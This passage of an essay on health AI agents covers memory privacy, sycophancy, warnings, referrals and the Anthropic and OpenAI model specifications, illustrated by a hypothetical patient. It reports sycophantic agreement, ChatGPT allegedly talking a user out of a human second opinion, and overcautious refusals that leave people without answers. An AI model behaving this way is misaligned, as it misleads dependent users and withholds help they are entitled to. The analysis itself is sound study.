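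Users can also limit what reaches the agent's memory. Dash and colleagues built two versions of Attribution Shield, their query-rewriting tool. One used a model trained on earlier examples, and the other gave a model ten examples along with its instructions. Both made questions more private, and the answers remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

The researchers tested it on questions that had led ChatGPT to save something without a long conversation beforehand. Such questions probably depend less on context than most of Ruth's. In one of the paper's examples, a woman had described symptoms such as excessive hunger and frequent urination, along with a blood sugar result. The trained version rewrote this as a question about whether the user could have diabetes based on "their personal data and symptoms", but left out the data and the symptoms. Dash and colleagues designed the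 tool for privacy and did not measure its effect on sycophancy or dependence.

### Changing the agent's manner

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives fairly good evidence that making a model less relationship-seeking reduces users' attachment, without making the model seem less helpful or reducing users' wellbeing. People found the cooler models less engaging mainly at the start, so a provider that chose between designs on first impressions would pick the warmer one. If it then adjusted the warmth to maximise engagement, it would end up close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

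*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles from a review of 106 papers. One is to discourage unhealthy dependency by removing features such as sycophancy, unclear boundaries, exaggerated claims, and language that encourages dependence. Another is to use warmth and similar social cues because they make people more willing to use an agent, though the paper warns about over-trust. It also cites a study in which warmth made agents more desirable teammates, even though competence better predicted how well they performed.

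These principles can conflict, and the review can't show how to balance them in a health agent. Only nine of the papers concerned health, and the principles are recommendations drawn from many different experiments that nobody has tested together as one design. One principle is to make clear at the start whether an agent is an assistant or a companion. This seems sensible but might not have helped Ruth, because her agent was plainly an assistant in January and its role changed gradually.

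An agent can be friendly and still disagree. The choice of model probably matters most here, because rates of inappropriate agreement varied far more between models than with the user's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest balancing the training data so that it includes enough cases where the user needed correcting. If most of the examples that reward agreement come from users who were right, a model may learn that agreement is good in general.

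OpenAI also asks its models not to tell people what they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). A provider that follows this rule may lose some customers, since most people chose the sycophantic style when Ibrahim and colleagues gave them a choice.

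### Warnings and referrals

A warning helps only if it appears more often on bad answers than on good ones. In the earlier example of 100 questions, Ruth's score was 60 + 32a − 12b, where a is the share of the agent's good corrections that she accepts and b is the share of its bad ones. If she accepts three-quarters of each, she scores 75. Suppose a general warning under every answer makes her accept only half of each. Then

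score = 60 + 32 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.5 = 70

so the warning has made her decisions worse. If the agent instead expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong, a might stay at 0.75 while b fell to 0.25, and she would score 81. That is slightly better than always following the agent. The benefit depends on the agent being able to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

Zhu and colleagues recommend making an agent consistent even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because people can learn to work around predictable errors. This is hard to accept for medical advice, because a patient can work around a consistent error about missed doses only if someone tells her about it.

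Referring users to a person raises a similar problem. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its general models, argues against a rule of always recommending professional help with emotional topics, because a model trained on that rule might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is helping. Too many prompts can also put users off. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people had little tolerance for interruptions that weren't urgent, and another in which frequent guidance made people more self-aware but made the agent seem less useful.

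Referrals should therefore depend on what is at stake. Changing a prescribed dose is a good reason to mention the clinic, while asking what a liver value means usually isn't. How long someone has used the agent should make no difference. In the Winters case, warnings allegedly became rarer even as his questions became more serious.

### Changing how the user decides

An agent could ask Ruth what she would do before it gives its own answer, so that she knows when they disagree. In the example, they disagree on 44 of the 100 questions. If she rang the clinic about those 44 and the clinic was always right, she would catch 12 of the agent's 20 mistakes, compared with about nine if she rang about 44 questions chosen at random.

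That is a modest gain for 44 phone calls, and it depends on her knowing something about the subject. If she were only guessing, she and the agent would disagree on 50 questions, and ringing about those would catch 10 mistakes, the same number as ringing about 50 chosen at random. Asking for her judgement first would therefore work better for questions about her budget or how a flare feels than for questions about drug doses. Answering first also takes time, and someone who has already given a wrong answer may be reluctant to give it up.

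The main benefit may be that the patient keeps the skills she already has. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm to learning. But those students were there to learn mathematics, whereas a patient who feels sick the night before a wedding wants an answer and could reasonably find hints infuriating.

A second opinion can be more informative than the user's own guess. Suppose a second agent also gets 80 of the 100 questions right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's. The two agents would disagree on 32 questions, and if Ruth rang the clinic about those, she would catch 16 of the first agent's 20 mistakes. But if the second agent makes 15 of the same 20 mistakes, they would disagree on only 10 questions, and Ruth would catch only five. Models trained on similar text probably share many errors, and two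 agents with the same notes about Ruth would share even more.

This suggests a cheap way to get a second opinion. The software could answer an important question twice, once with Ruth's notes and once with only her medical facts, and show her any important difference. In September, the second answer might have mentioned injections, and she would have found out why the first did not. The idea is untested, and it would not catch mistakes the model makes both with and without the notes.

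An agent that recommends a second opinion from another person should not then give the user reasons to dismiss it, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Winters.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". For example, a user can rely on Claude to write code if she doesn't want to learn to write it herself. It is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

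OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec lists human agency and care among its five values. Newsroom America reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", or more time to think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

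Ruth would probably endorse using her agent to understand her blood results. Her view on relying on it about a missed dose would depend on how well it handles such questions, which she doesn't know. She can't work this out by reflection, so Anthropic's test works only if the agent or its provider tells her. A good answer in September would explain the general guidance, admit what the agent could not judge from her records, and suggest ringing the nurse about both the dose and the sickness. Claude would have to do this without becoming vague, because under the constitution, poor medical answers given out of excessive caution are also a failure.

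The Model Spec would probably lead to much the same answer. 日本時事新聞 describes one of its examples, in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, rather than simply ordering the cake or refusing. The example offers limited guidance for Ruth's case because she never told her agent to make her ring the clinic before changing any dose. If she had done so in January, it could have asked her the same kind of question in September. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases.

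The two documents are harder to apply to Ruth's messages in December. Under the Spec, models should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not replace human relationships. But one of her goals at three in the morning is to let her husband sleep. Under Anthropic's approach, the agent could help with the pain and ask whether her husband knows how bad the nights have become. It could do that once without much risk, but not every night. To judge this well, it would need to remember how often she had written, so a strict limit on emotional memories could prevent it from noticing the pattern.

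Neither company promises that its models always behave this way. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and that they do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. Its constitution also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI lets companies building on its models change some of the defaults. A health agent that another company builds on either firm's model could therefore behave differently.

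### Are these measures paternalistic?

Ruth is an adult, and she may value a night's comfort or a pleasant wedding more than a provider thinks she should. The constitution warns against lecturing users or talking down to them about their ability to make informed decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wants as many of its rules as possible to be defaults that a user can set aside, partly to avoid being overprotective. The Spec also warns models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

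The objection is weak against most of the memory remedies. Recording a correction alongside a mistake takes no choice away from anyone, and telling Ruth about the injection note would have given her another option. The objection is stronger against delays, repeated referrals and refusals, which make it harder for people to get what they asked for.

Refusals can do the most damage, because some people have no other adviser. One ChatGPT user in the study by Dash and colleagues relied on it heavily because of money and limited access to doctors. Suppose an agent refuses a question and sends the user to a clinic, and a share q of such users get an answer there. Let h be the risk of serious harm with the agent's advice, c the risk with the clinic's, and n the risk with no advice. Refusing reduces harm only if

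q > (n − h) / (n − c)

In the NOHARM tests, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. If, to use invented figures, the agent's advice carried a 10% risk and the clinic's 2%, refusing to answer and referring users to the clinic would be safer than answering only if more than 77% of them got there. For milder problems, where doing nothing carried a 12% risk, more than 20% would have to get there. An agent that answers and also refers avoids most of this problem, because people who can't reach a clinic still have the answer.

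The provider's design may influence a user's choices, so respecting those choices isn't always enough. Someone who is already dependent may also be the first to switch off a safeguard. One compromise would be to let users set their own rules in advance, as in the lava cake example, and make them wait until the next day to relax those rules. While she was well, Ruth could ask for reminders to ring the clinic, and she could not cancel them in the middle of a bad night. Such reminders wouldn't help someone who has no clinic to ring. The agent could instead suggest a pharmacist or a free nurse helpline if there is one, and otherwise give the best answer it can.
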